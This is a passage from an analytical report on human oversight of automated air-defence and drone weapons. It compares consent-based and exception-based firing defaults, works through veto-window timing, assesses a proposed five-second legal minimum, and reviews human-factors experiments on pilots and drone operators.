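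The controllers had no hard time limit and still reached no consensus. Intervening early would cause disruption they could hardly justify, but waiting for evidence would mean taking over a situation that was already deteriorating. The study was small and used static radar pictures. Intervening also creates a lot of work for an air traffic controller, whereas a weapon operator may need only to press a button. But the operator faces the same choice between stopping a launch on little evidence and waiting until it is too late to stop it.

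### Counting the errors

Each default leads to its own kind of error. The U.S. Army says control of fire matters because failed engagements can have catastrophic consequences and fratricide is a constant risk. A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how the two errors trade off.

Let p be the share of proposed engagements that are wrong, for example because the object is a friendly aircraft. Let r be the chance that the operator reaches a verdict in time. When she does, let d be the chance that she rejects a wrong proposal and f the chance that she rejects a right one. Assume for now that these values are the same under both arrangements, and that she is equally likely to reach a verdict in time on right and wrong proposals.

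Under consent, the battery fires wrongly when the proposal is wrong and the operator reaches a verdict that fails to catch it. Under exception, it fires at every wrong proposal unless she catches it in time. A valid target goes unengaged under consent if she gives no verdict or refuses, but under exception only if she refuses. The expected errors per proposal are therefore:

| Error | By consent | By exception |
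|---|---|---|
| Wrong shot | p·r(1−d) | p(1−r·d) |
| Missed valid target | (1−p)(1−r+r·f) | (1−p)r·f |

Subtracting the columns shows that exception adds p(1−r) wrong shots and avoids (1−p)(1−r) missed targets. The factor 1−r, the share of proposals that get no answer, is in both terms and cancels out. As long as some proposals go unanswered, consent is better exactly when p times the harm of a wrong shot exceeds (1−p) times the harm of a missed target.

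If the system proposes to engage 1,000 tracks, with p = 0.02, r = 0.6, d = 0.5 and f = 0.05, then 20 proposals are wrong and 980 are right. Consent leads to 6 wrong shots and misses about 421 valid targets, while exception leads to 14 wrong shots and misses about 29. Exception therefore leads to 8 more wrong shots but engages 392 more valid targets. The break-even ratio is 392 divided by 8, or 49, so consent is better only if one wrong shot is worse than 49 missed targets.

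A ratio of 49 may be easy to exceed if the wrong shot would destroy an airliner and the missed targets are cheap drones heading for empty ground, but it would be very hard to justify if each missed target is a missile aimed at a barracks. The ratio does not depend on the operator's skill. A better operator makes fewer mistakes under both arrangements, but in this model her skill is no reason to prefer either one.

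### Where the assumptions fail

The weakest assumption is that unanswered proposals resemble the rest. Operators probably answer the easy cases and leave the ambiguous ones unanswered, where the system is more likely to be wrong. The two arrangements differ only in the unanswered cases, so p should be the share of wrong proposals among those. In the example, 400 proposals went unanswered, and 8 of them were wrong. If 16 were wrong, the break-even ratio would fall from 49 to 24. If the operator answered all but 50 proposals, and 10 of those 50 were wrong, the ratio would fall to 4.

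In a mass attack, an operator may instead be silent because dozens of real missiles are arriving together. If only one of the 400 unanswered proposals were wrong, the break-even ratio would be 399, which strongly favors management by exception. The best default therefore depends on why the operator is silent, but the battery usually cannot detect whether the operator is doubtful or overloaded.

Ambiguous objects can also be hostile. Gopalaswamy and Dant recall the January 2024 attack on Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan. An attack drone arrived while a friendly drone was returning, and nobody fired an interceptor. The attack killed three soldiers and wounded more than 40. Doubt about a returning friendly aircraft may justify raising p from 0.02 to 0.3, but at 0.3 the object is still more likely to be hostile than not.

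The value of p can also change within hours. According to the Marine Corps Times, the *Gettysburg*'s strike group had suffered repeated failures of its identification equipment and of Link 16, the data network connecting its ships and aircraft. The network was down for about three hours that evening. The *Gettysburg*'s watch team believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown". A commander who had estimated p from weeks when these systems worked would have badly underestimated it that night. If p rises from 0.02 to 0.2, the break-even ratio falls from 49 to 4.

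The arrangement may also change how the operator behaves, an effect that later experiments have measured. Suppose that having to approve every shot leads her to approve almost automatically. She answers 95 percent of proposals but catches only a tenth of the wrong ones, and refuses 1 percent of the right ones. Consent then produces about 17 wrong shots and 58 missed targets. With the original values, an attentive operator with a veto would allow 14 wrong shots and 29 missed targets, so exception would be better on both counts. If having a veto instead makes her inattentive, so that she reaches a verdict on only a tenth of the proposals, exception produces 19 wrong shots out of a possible 20. The break-even ratio against the original consent battery is then about 32.

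The calculation also leaves out the cost and supply of interceptors. With one interceptor per shot, the battery in the example fires about 565 under consent and 965 under exception. Gopalaswamy and Dant note that US warships in the Red Sea shot down drones with interceptors that cost a hundred times more than the drones. A battery that fires unless someone objects may hit every target and still run out of missiles before the attack ends. But a missed target may be engaged later if another battery can reach it or if the operator takes a little longer to decide.

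These objections cast more doubt on any particular number than on the comparison. To choose a default, a commander must still estimate how often the system is wrong in the cases nobody answers, and how bad each kind of error would be. When there is almost no time to answer, r is close to zero, and the choice is between a weapon that hardly ever fires and one that fires at nearly everything it proposes to engage. Cowen and Williams' exception for such situations is reasonable when most of those proposals are right and a miss would be disastrous, but lack of time alone does not justify it.

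### What happens when the time runs out

When a timer expires, the system can fire, hold fire, extend the time or pass the decision to another person.

Firing when the veto period expires is management by exception in the usual sense. It suits threats that few friendly objects resemble, such as a ballistic missile descending on a defended city. In the 2017 interceptor test, however, a crew labeled a ballistic missile friendly.

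If the system holds fire when the operator's time runs out, the arrangement is management by consent with a deadline, even if the screen looks like that of a battery that would fire. Forces can also end up holding fire by default without having chosen to. In December 2023, drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. The base detected them, but according to Gopalaswamy and Dant, it couldn't establish their purpose, and nobody had the authority to act.

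Extending the time helps an operator who is waiting for evidence. In the airfield example, headquarters answers after a minute, when the object is still 140 seconds away. A thirty-second timer has launched the interceptor by then, but one forty-second extension would have let the operator hear the answer first. The display standard *MIL-STD-1477C(MI)* provides a marker that shows the seconds left until the last possible launch, which is the limit for any extension. Waiting that long may leave no time for a second interceptor if the first one misses. An extension also doesn't help if the operator has fainted.

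Passing the decision to a second person helps when the operator has fainted or is busy with another track. It helps much less when the object is ambiguous, because the second person may see the same label on the same kind of screen, with less time to question it. The sector headquarters might know more about friendly flights, but in the example it takes a minute to answer the phone.

Extending the time or passing the decision on only delays the choice. If there is no answer by the last possible moment, the system must either fire or hold fire, so somebody must choose a default in advance. The default can vary with the type of target. The break-even ratio is 999 if one in a thousand proposals against ballistic missiles is wrong, but 4 if one in five proposals against aircraft-like tracks is wrong. A battery could therefore fire by default at ballistic missiles and hold fire by default against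 aircraft-like tracks, though a misclassified track would get the wrong default.

The default can also change during a battle, as Guetlein proposes for Golden Dome. Gopalaswamy and Dant ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, and what happens once an adversary learns what triggers the change. If a battery switches from holding fire to firing by default when it detects twenty tracks at once, an enemy could send twenty cheap decoys while the defender's own aircraft are returning, and the battery might fire on them.

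## The veto window: how much time the operator has

Whether a battery works by consent or by exception, the number of mistakes it makes depends on how often its operator decides in time. The operator's veto window is much shorter than the target's flight, because it opens only after the target has been classified and must close early enough for the interceptor to reach the target.

### Working back from the intercept

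Suppose a radar detects a missile 30 kilometres away, approaching at 700 metres per second. The battery has to intercept it 5 kilometres out, and the interceptor needs 5 seconds to get there. The missile covers the 25 kilometres between those two points in 35.7 seconds, so the battery must launch within 30.7 seconds of detection. If the software takes 10 seconds to classify the track and propose an engagement, the operator has 20.7 seconds. These numbers are invented, but the subtraction works for any system:

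window = (detection range − intercept range) ÷ speed − interceptor flight time − classification time − other delays

Other, easily forgotten delays also shorten the window. It would fall to 17.7 seconds if the display showed the proposal one second late and the launcher could not be halted in the last two seconds before launch.

A faster missile or later detection shortens the operator's window by a much larger proportion than the total time. If the missile flies twice as fast, the time from detection to the latest launch falls from 30.7 to 12.9 seconds, but her window falls from 20.7 to 2.9. If the radar detects the original missile at 20 kilometres instead of 30, she has 6.4 seconds. Classification and interceptor flight take as long as before, so the whole reduction comes out of her time. If the software classified the track in 5 seconds instead of 10, she would gain 5 seconds, provided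 that the designers left them to her and the faster classification was as reliable.

*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020), a US Naval Postgraduate School project, uses published ranges and speeds to calculate time budgets. A Chinese DF-17 hypersonic missile that a Navy Aegis ship detects at 310 kilometres arrives about a minute and a half later. The project divides this time equally among 17 steps, from collecting sensor data to authorising a second attack, which gives each step a little over five seconds. If one step runs long, the others must make up the time or the defence fails. The project leaves no decisions to people for this threat.

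In a slower case, with 9.7 minutes available, Jones and colleagues first used the risk of each step to decide how much to automate it, and kept people involved in choosing and approving the attack. The sequence took too long, so they automated more of it. They had no open data on how long air defence crews take to decide, so they assumed an unaided human decision would take about three and a half minutes, one-seventeenth of the time available against a slow drone. The result is weaker than it looks, since people were too slow in the model partly because of that assumption.

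US warships in the Red Sea have been shooting down Houthi missiles and drones. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper estimated in an interview with CBS that a missile takes about 75 seconds from launch to impact, The Palestine Chronicle reported. He said a destroyer's captain has 9 to 15 of those seconds, or 12 to 20 percent of the flight, to decide whether to shoot it down. CBS News also reported that crews often have only seconds to decide.

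### Several tracks at once

If five missiles like the one in the example arrive together, their 20.7-second windows all run at the same time. An operator who needs 8 seconds to review each missile finishes two and is partway through the third when the windows close. Under consent, the remaining three go unengaged, while under exception the battery engages them without a completed review.

The total number of targets matters less than how closely they are bunched. If the same five proposals appear five seconds apart, the operator can review them all, but she finishes the fifth with only 0.7 seconds to spare and would be too late for a sixth. A Task & Purpose article on the deployment of the US destroyer *Carney* mentions a ten-hour period in which the Houthis fired at least twelve attack drones and two cruise missiles. Spread evenly, these would arrive at an unhurried pace, but the total doesn't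 show how many were in the air at once, which determines the load.

A second operator would raise the number of tracks reviewed from two to four if the operators spend no time deciding who takes which.

### Some reviews take much longer than others

An operator's review time varies from case to case. She will probably approve an obvious missile quickly and spend much longer on an object that might be a returning aircraft. A lognormal distribution is a convenient way to represent this because it has a long tail of slow cases. Suppose her median review time is 8 seconds and its natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5. About two-thirds of her reviews then take between 5 and 13 seconds. The chance that she finishes within t seconds is Φ(ln(t/8)/0.5), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

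The table applies this to 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are wrong. As in the earlier calculation, an operator who finishes a review rejects half of the wrong proposals and 5 percent of the right ones. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Window | Reviews finished | Valid targets missed under consent | Wrong shots under exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 17% | about 820 | 18 |
| 10 seconds | 67% | about 350 | 13 |
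| 20 seconds | 97% | about 80 | 10 |

With a five-second window, the consent battery hardly defends anything, and the veto prevents only 2 of the 20 wrong shots. A longer window helps both batteries, but even unlimited time would leave 10 wrong shots, because this operator fails to recognise half of the mistakes she examines.

The table also makes short windows look better than they are. If the doubtful tracks take longest to assess, a ten-second window cuts off many of the cases where a person might have changed the outcome.

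Variation also makes the five-missile case worse. If each review time varies in this way, she has only about a 70 percent chance of finishing even two of the five reviews within 20.7 seconds.

Most measured times come from studies of drivers taking over from automated cars. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) describes an experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton with 26 people in a simulator at 70 miles per hour. The participants took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, and were slower when they had been busy with something else. Nearly all of the illustrative distribution lies inside that range, so its spread is believable, although taking the wheel is a different task from judging a target.

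Stanton advised designers to allow for the full range of drivers. By that standard, the median review time is a poor guide to the length of a veto window. The operator needs about 18 seconds, more than twice the median, to finish 95 percent of the illustrative reviews. In the 9 to 15 seconds that Cooper gives a captain, the operator would finish between 59 and 90 percent of them.

### What has to fit into the window

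Within the window, the operator has to notice the alert, understand what the system proposes, look for evidence against it, decide, and press a button early enough for the command to take effect. An 8-second review might consist of 1 second to notice, 2 to understand, 3.5 to look for contrary evidence, 1 to decide and 0.5 to act. If the operator has only 5 seconds, the other steps still take 4.5, which leaves half a second to look for contrary evidence. That step is the easiest to drop, because the operator can press the button without doing it.

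People can be physically ready to act before they know what is going on. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) summarises a simulator experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues in which drivers looked away from their other task about half a second after the car asked them to take over. Their hands were on the wheel after 1.5 seconds, but they took about 3 seconds to check a mirror. An operator's reaction time is therefore a bad measure of the time she needs.

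Some evidence also takes time to appear, however quick the operator is. Unless the display shows whether an aircraft is climbing or diving, she has to compare its height at different moments to find out. The crew of the *Vincennes* got the direction wrong. In the airfield example, the officer who knew about friendly flights took a minute to answer the phone.

A visible countdown can also change the operator's judgement by drawing her attention away from the evidence on the same screen and changing the question she is trying to answer. With plenty of time, she can try to identify the object, but as the countdown nears zero she has to decide whether she knows enough to override the default. Under management by exception, she may let the weapon fire because she lacks the proof to justify a veto, as in the airfield example. Under management by consent, an operator who fears the object is a missile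 may approve early because she is worried about running out of time.

The closest experimental evidence again comes from drivers. In *Take over!*, Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) showed 32 people animated clips from the driver's seat of an automated car. Some clips ended just short of a stationary car, and the viewers had to choose whether to steer left, steer right, brake or do nothing. After watching for 3 to 9 seconds, they chose correctly about 95 percent of the time when there was no hazard and 75 to 80 percent when there was one. Choosing the right manoeuvre is harder than recognising that nothing is wrong, so the lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the threat impaired their judgement.

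The one-second clips gave clearer evidence of narrowed attention. Only 10 percent of viewers were looking in the rear-view mirror at the end of clips with a hazard, compared with 48 percent for clips without one. Lu and colleagues compare this to a crime witness, who may stare at the weapon and miss everything else. In clips of three seconds or longer, however, the hazard did not significantly affect how well people could reconstruct the scene. Longer clips also did little to improve their choice of manoeuvre, probably because the cars blocking their escape became apparent only at the end.

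Viewers in these experiments saw no countdown and did not know how long each clip would last. Lu and colleagues noted in their 2017 study that people who know in advance how much time they have might look at a scene differently. A countdown could even help, since an operator who knows she has 20 seconds can plan which checks to make. Its effect on a firing decision still has to be inferred.

### A legal minimum of five seconds

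In April 2026, the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement (*Hands on the Trigger*, 2026). In June, Carson, the group's president, and Steinhauser and Beall, who lead allied groups, urged the armed services committees to add language to the annual defence bill that keeps people in control of lethal decisions (*NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons*, 2026).

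In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik makes a detailed case for requiring five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the engagement. She imagines an intelligence officer on a destroyer whose screen shows a fast attack craft, a confidence score of 94 percent and an immediate request for authorisation. The officer has time to read the score but not to ask what accounts for the remaining 6 percent. Viteznik does not settle whether the weapon should fire or hold if the officer has not responded after five seconds, so the rule could apply to a consent system or a veto system.

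The broad exemptions cover active protection systems (which protect a vehicle by shooting down rockets and anti-tank missiles within milliseconds), weapons that intercept incoming artillery and mortar rounds, and "other inbound intercepts". The five seconds would apply by default to lethal decisions that are not time-critical, whether against people or against platforms such as vehicles, ships and aircraft. Commanders could waive this default for operational need.

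Exempting interceptions of incoming munitions makes sense when they arrive too fast for the operator to intervene. But the operator may need to check whether an object is a munition or an aircraft. In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet after classifying it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. An exemption based on the system's classification would have removed the five seconds from that engagement. A rule based on the type of weapon system would avoid this problem, but it would have to apply to air defence batteries, which often have to fire at missiles quickly.

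Viteznik uses the Tornado case as evidence for her proposal. By her account, less than ten seconds passed between detection and impact, too little for a trained operator to override the recommendation. That time also included classification and the interceptor's flight, so on her figures the operator's window was even shorter. She concedes that a five-second minimum would not have fixed the problem, although she thinks it could make a fix possible. Holding the launch for five seconds would have given the crew more time, but the case does not show that they would have used it to discover the mistake.

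Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that autonomous weapons are most valuable, and also most dangerous, when combat is fast and communications are broken. A commander would have the strongest reason to waive the five-second minimum in those same conditions. The rule would then apply mainly in calmer situations, where a crew might have taken five seconds anyway.

The minimum also applies to each recommendation separately. If five appear together, the same five seconds can count for all of them, which leaves the operator an average of one second for each. A rule meant to protect her time would need to account for how many decisions she faces.

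### Where the five seconds come from

Viteznik takes her lower bound from studies of drivers. She writes that people cannot build even minimal situation awareness in less than about three seconds. Their understanding improves with more time, but the gains diminish after about seven seconds. Five seconds is the middle of that range.

The seven-second figure matches one of several thresholds that Lu and colleagues found in a 2017 experiment. They showed 34 people animated motorway scenes lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and asked them to rebuild each scene from above. Errors about which lane a car was in levelled off at 3 seconds, errors in the number of cars at 7, and errors in their overall positions at 12. Estimates of relative speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds. None of the clips lasted five seconds, so the proposed five-second minimum is an interpolation.

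The three-second figure has less support beyond the result about lanes. In a pilot for the same study, seven people pressed a key once they felt they could safely take over. The minimum was 3 seconds, but they generally considered 12 seconds sufficient. Feeling ready is also weak evidence of being ready, because in the main experiment, whether people thought they had had enough time was not significantly related to how accurately they rebuilt the scenes.

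Counting cars tests only perception of what is there, the first of the three levels of situation awareness that Viteznik lists. The third level, projecting what will happen next, depends on speed, which took the drivers longest to judge. Lu and colleagues declined to recommend a general lead time because the time people need depends so much on the complexity of the traffic. They also warned that the times they measured may be too short for real driving, since their participants were not distracted and knew they would have to reproduce the scene.

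Other studies point to longer times. Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, gave drivers 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds' warning before a place where a hidden hazard might appear. Drivers needed at least 8 seconds to anticipate the hazard as well as those who had been driving all along. The UK government's *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge* gives a range of 3 to 20 seconds across studies.

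It is uncertain how far these findings apply to weapons. An operator who has been watching her screen already knows part of the situation, and the console shows a target's speed as a number, so she may need less time than a driver who has just looked up from a game. But the driver sees the cars directly, while the operator has to judge whether a symbol is wrong, and none of these experiments tested that.

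For an upper bound on the veto window, Viteznik cites research in which a ten-second delay made soldiers worse at identifying targets. This appears to be *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011), which tested the effect of outdated position data rather than the time available to veto an engagement. Its 24 volunteers played infantry soldiers in a simulation and could consult a map of friendly positions. When the map was ten seconds out of date, they still shot more than 90 percent of the enemies but also significantly more friends, even when they knew about the delay. Bryant and Smith called the choice of ten seconds somewhat arbitrary.

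The volunteers did worse because their information was old. Nobody made them wait before shooting, so the experiment does not show how long an operator should have to think. It is more relevant to the design of the display. If an air defence screen is ten seconds behind, a friendly jet flying at 250 metres per second is 2.5 kilometres from where the operator sees it, and a longer veto window will not help her unless the screen catches up.

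### Too slow and too short

Viteznik accepts that a five-second minimum will be a disadvantage if China or Russia fields weapons that engage at machine speed. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, objects more sharply that a reviewer who only signs off on what the machine proposes slows it down without making it safer. The article proposes either slowing or narrowing the system until real review is possible, or admitting that the decision is autonomous and building the controls around that.

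In the missile example, suppose the interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second. If the battery launches as soon as the software has classified the missile, the interceptor reaches it 13.5 kilometres out, and the battery has 7.2 seconds to launch another if the first misses. If the battery waits five seconds before the first launch, it has only 4.2 seconds after a miss. That is too little for another five-second wait, so the rule prevents a second shot. The window for the missile flying twice as fast is 2.9 seconds, so a battery that waits five could not launch in time.

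Viteznik's exemptions would cover both missiles. Where the minimum applies, the delay usually makes little difference. In five seconds, an attack craft doing 40 knots moves about 100 metres, and a building stays in place. The tempo objection is therefore strongest against a rule without exemptions, which nobody at Americans for Responsible Innovation is proposing. The objection has more force when two crewed platforms are about to fire at each other and the first shot may decide the fight.

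The opposite objection, that five seconds is too short, seems to me harder to answer.

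## What experiments show about operators approving and vetoing

Extra seconds help an operator only if she uses them to look for a reason to refuse. Since the late 1990s, psychologists and engineers have tested whether people do this, mostly with airline pilots in flight simulators and volunteers supervising several drones on a screen. No participant fired a real weapon, but many had to notice that a machine was about to make a mistake and stop it.

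### What pilots prefer

In 1998 Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter published a survey that asked 206 airline pilots about management by consent, management by exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred consent, most often because it kept them in control. Their preference shifted towards exception when time was short, they were very busy, or the task was not critical.

These answers conflict when applied to air defence. The pilots leaned towards management by exception when they were busy and short of time, as an operator facing several incoming missiles would be. But they stayed with management by consent for critical tasks, and deciding whether to fire is about as critical as a task can be.

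The pilots also had reason to be wary, since 78.2 percent of them, or about 161, said that automation had surprised them at some point. Many found it too easy to override, too difficult, or both. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, a review written for the US Air Force, cites a study in which more than three-quarters of the override problems pilots reported concerned reprogramming the system rather than taking over by hand. A weapon operator can veto a launch with one press, but if these pilots are a guide, she will have more trouble with the steps that follow, such as correcting the label so that the battery does not propose the same shot again.

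### Consent in a flight simulator

Operators may prefer management by consent without being good at it. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots each fly eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control instructions. The automation needed the pilot's consent, and each descent contained a different conflict that should have made the pilot refuse or step in.

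*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) divides such conflicts into two kinds. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong, for example because it tells the pilot to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is acceptable, but the automation does more than the pilot expects, does less, or carries out the instruction in an unexpected way.

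The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They did worst on implementation conflicts, particularly when the automation did more than they expected. In an example from Olson's review, some flight computers delete the altitude restrictions for the descent when a pilot selects a different runway, because a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the pilot to obey those restrictions. Pilots often miss the deletion because they check that the expected change has happened and have no reason to check anything else.

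Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the automation and the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do. Weapon operators could run into the same problem. An operator who approves a shot at one track expects one launch. If the software treats her approval as also covering a second track flying alongside, she may not find out until the second interceptor launches.

Olson's doctoral thesis, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), reports that high trust in air traffic control made pilots worse at detecting errors, which is easy to understand when the error is in the controller's instruction. Low trust in the automation also made them worse at it, which does not fit well with the common view that people miss a machine's errors because they trust it too much. Perhaps the pilots who distrusted the automation understood it less well and so could not predict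 what it would do, but this is a guess.

Olson's review describes a 1999 simulator study of a system that saved pilots work by loading air traffic control's instructions straight into the aircraft's computers. Pilots who used it knew less about the state of their own aircraft and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they were slow to respond or did the wrong thing, such as looking for a fault in the autopilot. The other pilots probably read the altitude because they had to enter it by hand. An approve button removes that incidental check, so operators may know less about what they are approving when consent is easier to give.

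The subjects were trained pilots doing a version of their own job, which makes this evidence stronger than most. But all eight descents contained a conflict, while a battery's proposals may be wrong one time in fifty or less. People probably search less carefully when errors are rare, so battery operators could do worse than these pilots. However, a proposal to fire one interceptor at one track is easier to understand than a change to a flight plan, though harder to check against independent evidence.

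### Consent and exception compared directly

Olson and Sarter tested only management by consent. In 2002, Heath Ruff, S. Narayanan and Mark Draper compared it with management by exception and manual control, for operators supervising up to four simulated unmanned aircraft. The researchers also varied the accuracy of the decision aids.

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues, 2007) reports that management by consent produced the highest performance scores, the best ratings for situation awareness and the most trust. When the aids were less reliable, trust fell as the number of aircraft rose, but it improved when operators took an active part in planning and carrying out decisions. Ruff and colleagues thought that lower trust partly explained why performance also fell with unreliable aids.

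This supports Billings' argument that giving consent keeps people involved, but the advantage has not been consistent. Ruff and four colleagues ran a follow-up in 2004. Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* reports that it found no difference. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues cite the 2002 and 2004 papers together as evidence that consent is better, which makes the finding look more certain than it is.

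Cummings and Mitchell also object that Ruff's team gave each system a single level of automation, although an operator of several drones has to handle flying, navigation and the mission itself. It is therefore unclear which kind of approval helped. Approving a route gives an operator a reason to look at the map, but she may learn less from approving a strike, which comes later. Four aircraft are also few enough for one person to answer most proposals, so the comparison barely tested the main drawback of consent, which appears when proposals arrive faster than the operator can review them.

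### A thirty-second veto over drone strikes

At MIT, Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell tried to avoid the first problem by automating flying and navigation in the same way for everyone and varying only the help with the mission. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) gives the fullest account of the experiment. Twelve people, mostly students, with an average age of 26, trained for 90 to 120 minutes. Each then supervised four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences in two half-hour sessions. One session had 7 unexpected events, such as new threats or changed orders, and the other had 13. Both had 19 targets. For each target, participants had 10 seconds to arm the weapon and then 20 seconds to fire it, though late arming could run into the firing time.

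Three participants worked at each of four levels of automation:

- "Manual" participants had a table of targets and times.
- "Passive" participants had the same information on a coloured timeline.
- "Active" participants also had warnings about busy periods ahead and advice on which deadlines to postpone.
- "Super-active" participants had a computer that armed and fired for them. Up to 30 seconds before each action, a box appeared that let them veto it.

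Only the super-active level was management by exception. At the other three, nothing fired unless the participant fired it.

In the quieter session, all four groups performed about equally well. In the busier one, the active group did significantly worse than the exception group, but the exception group was not significantly better than the manual or passive groups. Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee, in *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management*, attribute the active group's worse performance to the warnings. The computer highlighted possible conflicts up to 15 minutes ahead, though its predictions that far ahead were uncertain. Participants kept asking to postpone deadlines and neglected what the drones were doing at that moment.

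Cummings and Mitchell treat the active level as the closest match to management by consent, so they contrast its poor result with Ruff's finding. The match is loose, because the computer gave advice about the schedule and never proposed a shot for approval. The result is a good reason to be careful with prominent warnings about the future, but it provides little evidence on whether people should approve each strike.

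### Eight wrong strikes

The same experiment also tested whether participants would stop a strike they had orders not to carry out. From time to time, participants received a red message, with a sound, that a target was no longer on the list. They attacked such targets anyway eight times in all, seven of them in the busier session. Each participant had nominally five opportunities to make this mistake, or 60 for the whole group, which gives an error rate of about 13 percent. The true number of opportunities varied because a drone had to reach the target first.

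The difference between busy and quiet sessions was statistically significant. The difference between levels of automation was not (p = 0.878), and chance alone would usually produce differences at least that large. The manual group destroyed the most wrong targets, and the exception group destroyed more than the passive and active groups. Cummings and Mitchell nevertheless see signs of automation bias in the exception group's result, but the manual group cannot have been relying on the computer to fire correctly, because its members did all the firing themselves. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the manual group's way of scanning the screens had become so habitual that they missed the cancellations. With three people in each group, a single careless participant could have produced either group's result.

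The exception group correctly called off an attack in 13 cases. Its members used the veto box in only five of these. In the other eight, they removed the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues take this as a sign that the participants understood the situation and were not just clicking on boxes. It also shows how much a veto can depend on what an operator can do outside the veto window. Someone who learns early that a target is off limits can cancel the attack without waiting for a countdown.

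The exception group also had the best scores for understanding the current situation, though not for predicting what would happen next. The scoring favoured exception, so this is only weak evidence against the fear that people with only a veto lose track of events. The researchers had planned to measure situation awareness with written questions during the session, but the answers did not agree with expert observers' ratings, so they used the ratings instead. These ratings partly covered how long drones waited at their targets because the participant had lost track of them. Under exception the computer fired without being told, so a participant who forgot to fire could hardly cause a delay. The exception group would therefore have scored well on that measure even if its members had paid no more attention than anyone else.

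This experiment resembles air defence less than its 30-second veto suggests. Participants learned of each mistake from an explicit order, whereas the operator at the airfield has to suspect on her own that a label is wrong. The targets were in known places, and participants had at most two hours of training. Even with a written cancellation and a sound alert, they made the wrong strike about one time in eight, and doubtful tracks would presumably be harder.

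### How many vehicles one person can manage

The strongest argument for exception is that it lets one person supervise more weapons. Engineers often estimate this capacity with a simple formula from research on ground robots:

capacity = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back to that standard. If a drone can operate for 60 seconds without attention and then needs 15 seconds of it, one person can control five drones, because she can attend to the other four before the first needs her again.

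Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that this is too optimistic because vehicles often have to wait. Some wait in a queue while the operator deals with another vehicle. Others wait because she hasn't noticed that they need help. Adding this waiting time to the interaction time gives:

capacity = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

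If each drone in the example waits 15 seconds on average, capacity falls from five to three. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulations of multiple drones, accounting for waits reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67 percent. Under management by exception, predicted capacity also fell, by 36 percent, because operators failed to notice problems, even though vehicles no longer stop for approval and the queue should be shorter. In the strike experiment, Mitchell and colleagues attributed 63 percent of all waiting in the quieter session and 72 percent in the busier one to lost situation awareness.

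The exception group in that experiment had the shortest total waits. But its members answered written questions from their imaginary commanders about as slowly as the manual group did, which suggests that they had little attention to spare. Mitchell and colleagues think these operators had to work harder mentally to keep up with a process they were no longer running. So management by exception can help a system get more done without making the supervisor's job much easier.

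For a comparison across experiments, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues took the largest number of vehicles that an operator had controlled effectively in each of several studies, and judged afterwards what level of automation each study had used. They report that capacity settles at four or five vehicles when an operator with some navigation help approves mission decisions, and rises to between eight and twelve once exception appears in the mission or navigation tasks. These are the six studies with more than two vehicles:

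| What the operator supervised | Navigation | Mission decisions | Most per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones, in Ruff's studies | Consent to exception | Consent | 4 |
| Combat drones with target proposals | Consent | Consent | 4 |
| Strike drones, in Cummings' studies | Consent | Choice of options to consent | 5 |
| Munitions that search for targets | Fully automatic | Consent to exception | 8 |
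| Air traffic | Exception | None | 11 |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | Fully automatic | Consent | 12 |

The highest number of vehicles per operator comes from a system that needed consent for mission decisions. Like the search munitions, it navigated fully automatically. Going by these studies, one person can supervise more vehicles if she doesn't have to steer them, but there is much less evidence that she must also give up approving what they attack. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues add that Tomahawks and search munitions fly fast and in only one direction, so operators have little time to do more than set their goals.

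The table's compilers acknowledge that its levels are rough, because they assigned them to experiments designed for other purposes. Ruff's studies compared management by exception with management by consent, yet the table classes their mission decisions as consent alone. An experiment that tested no more than four aircraft also cannot show that five would have been too many. The original researchers generally counted an operator as effective if expert observers found her performance acceptable, a standard that is hard to compare between a missile and an airliner.

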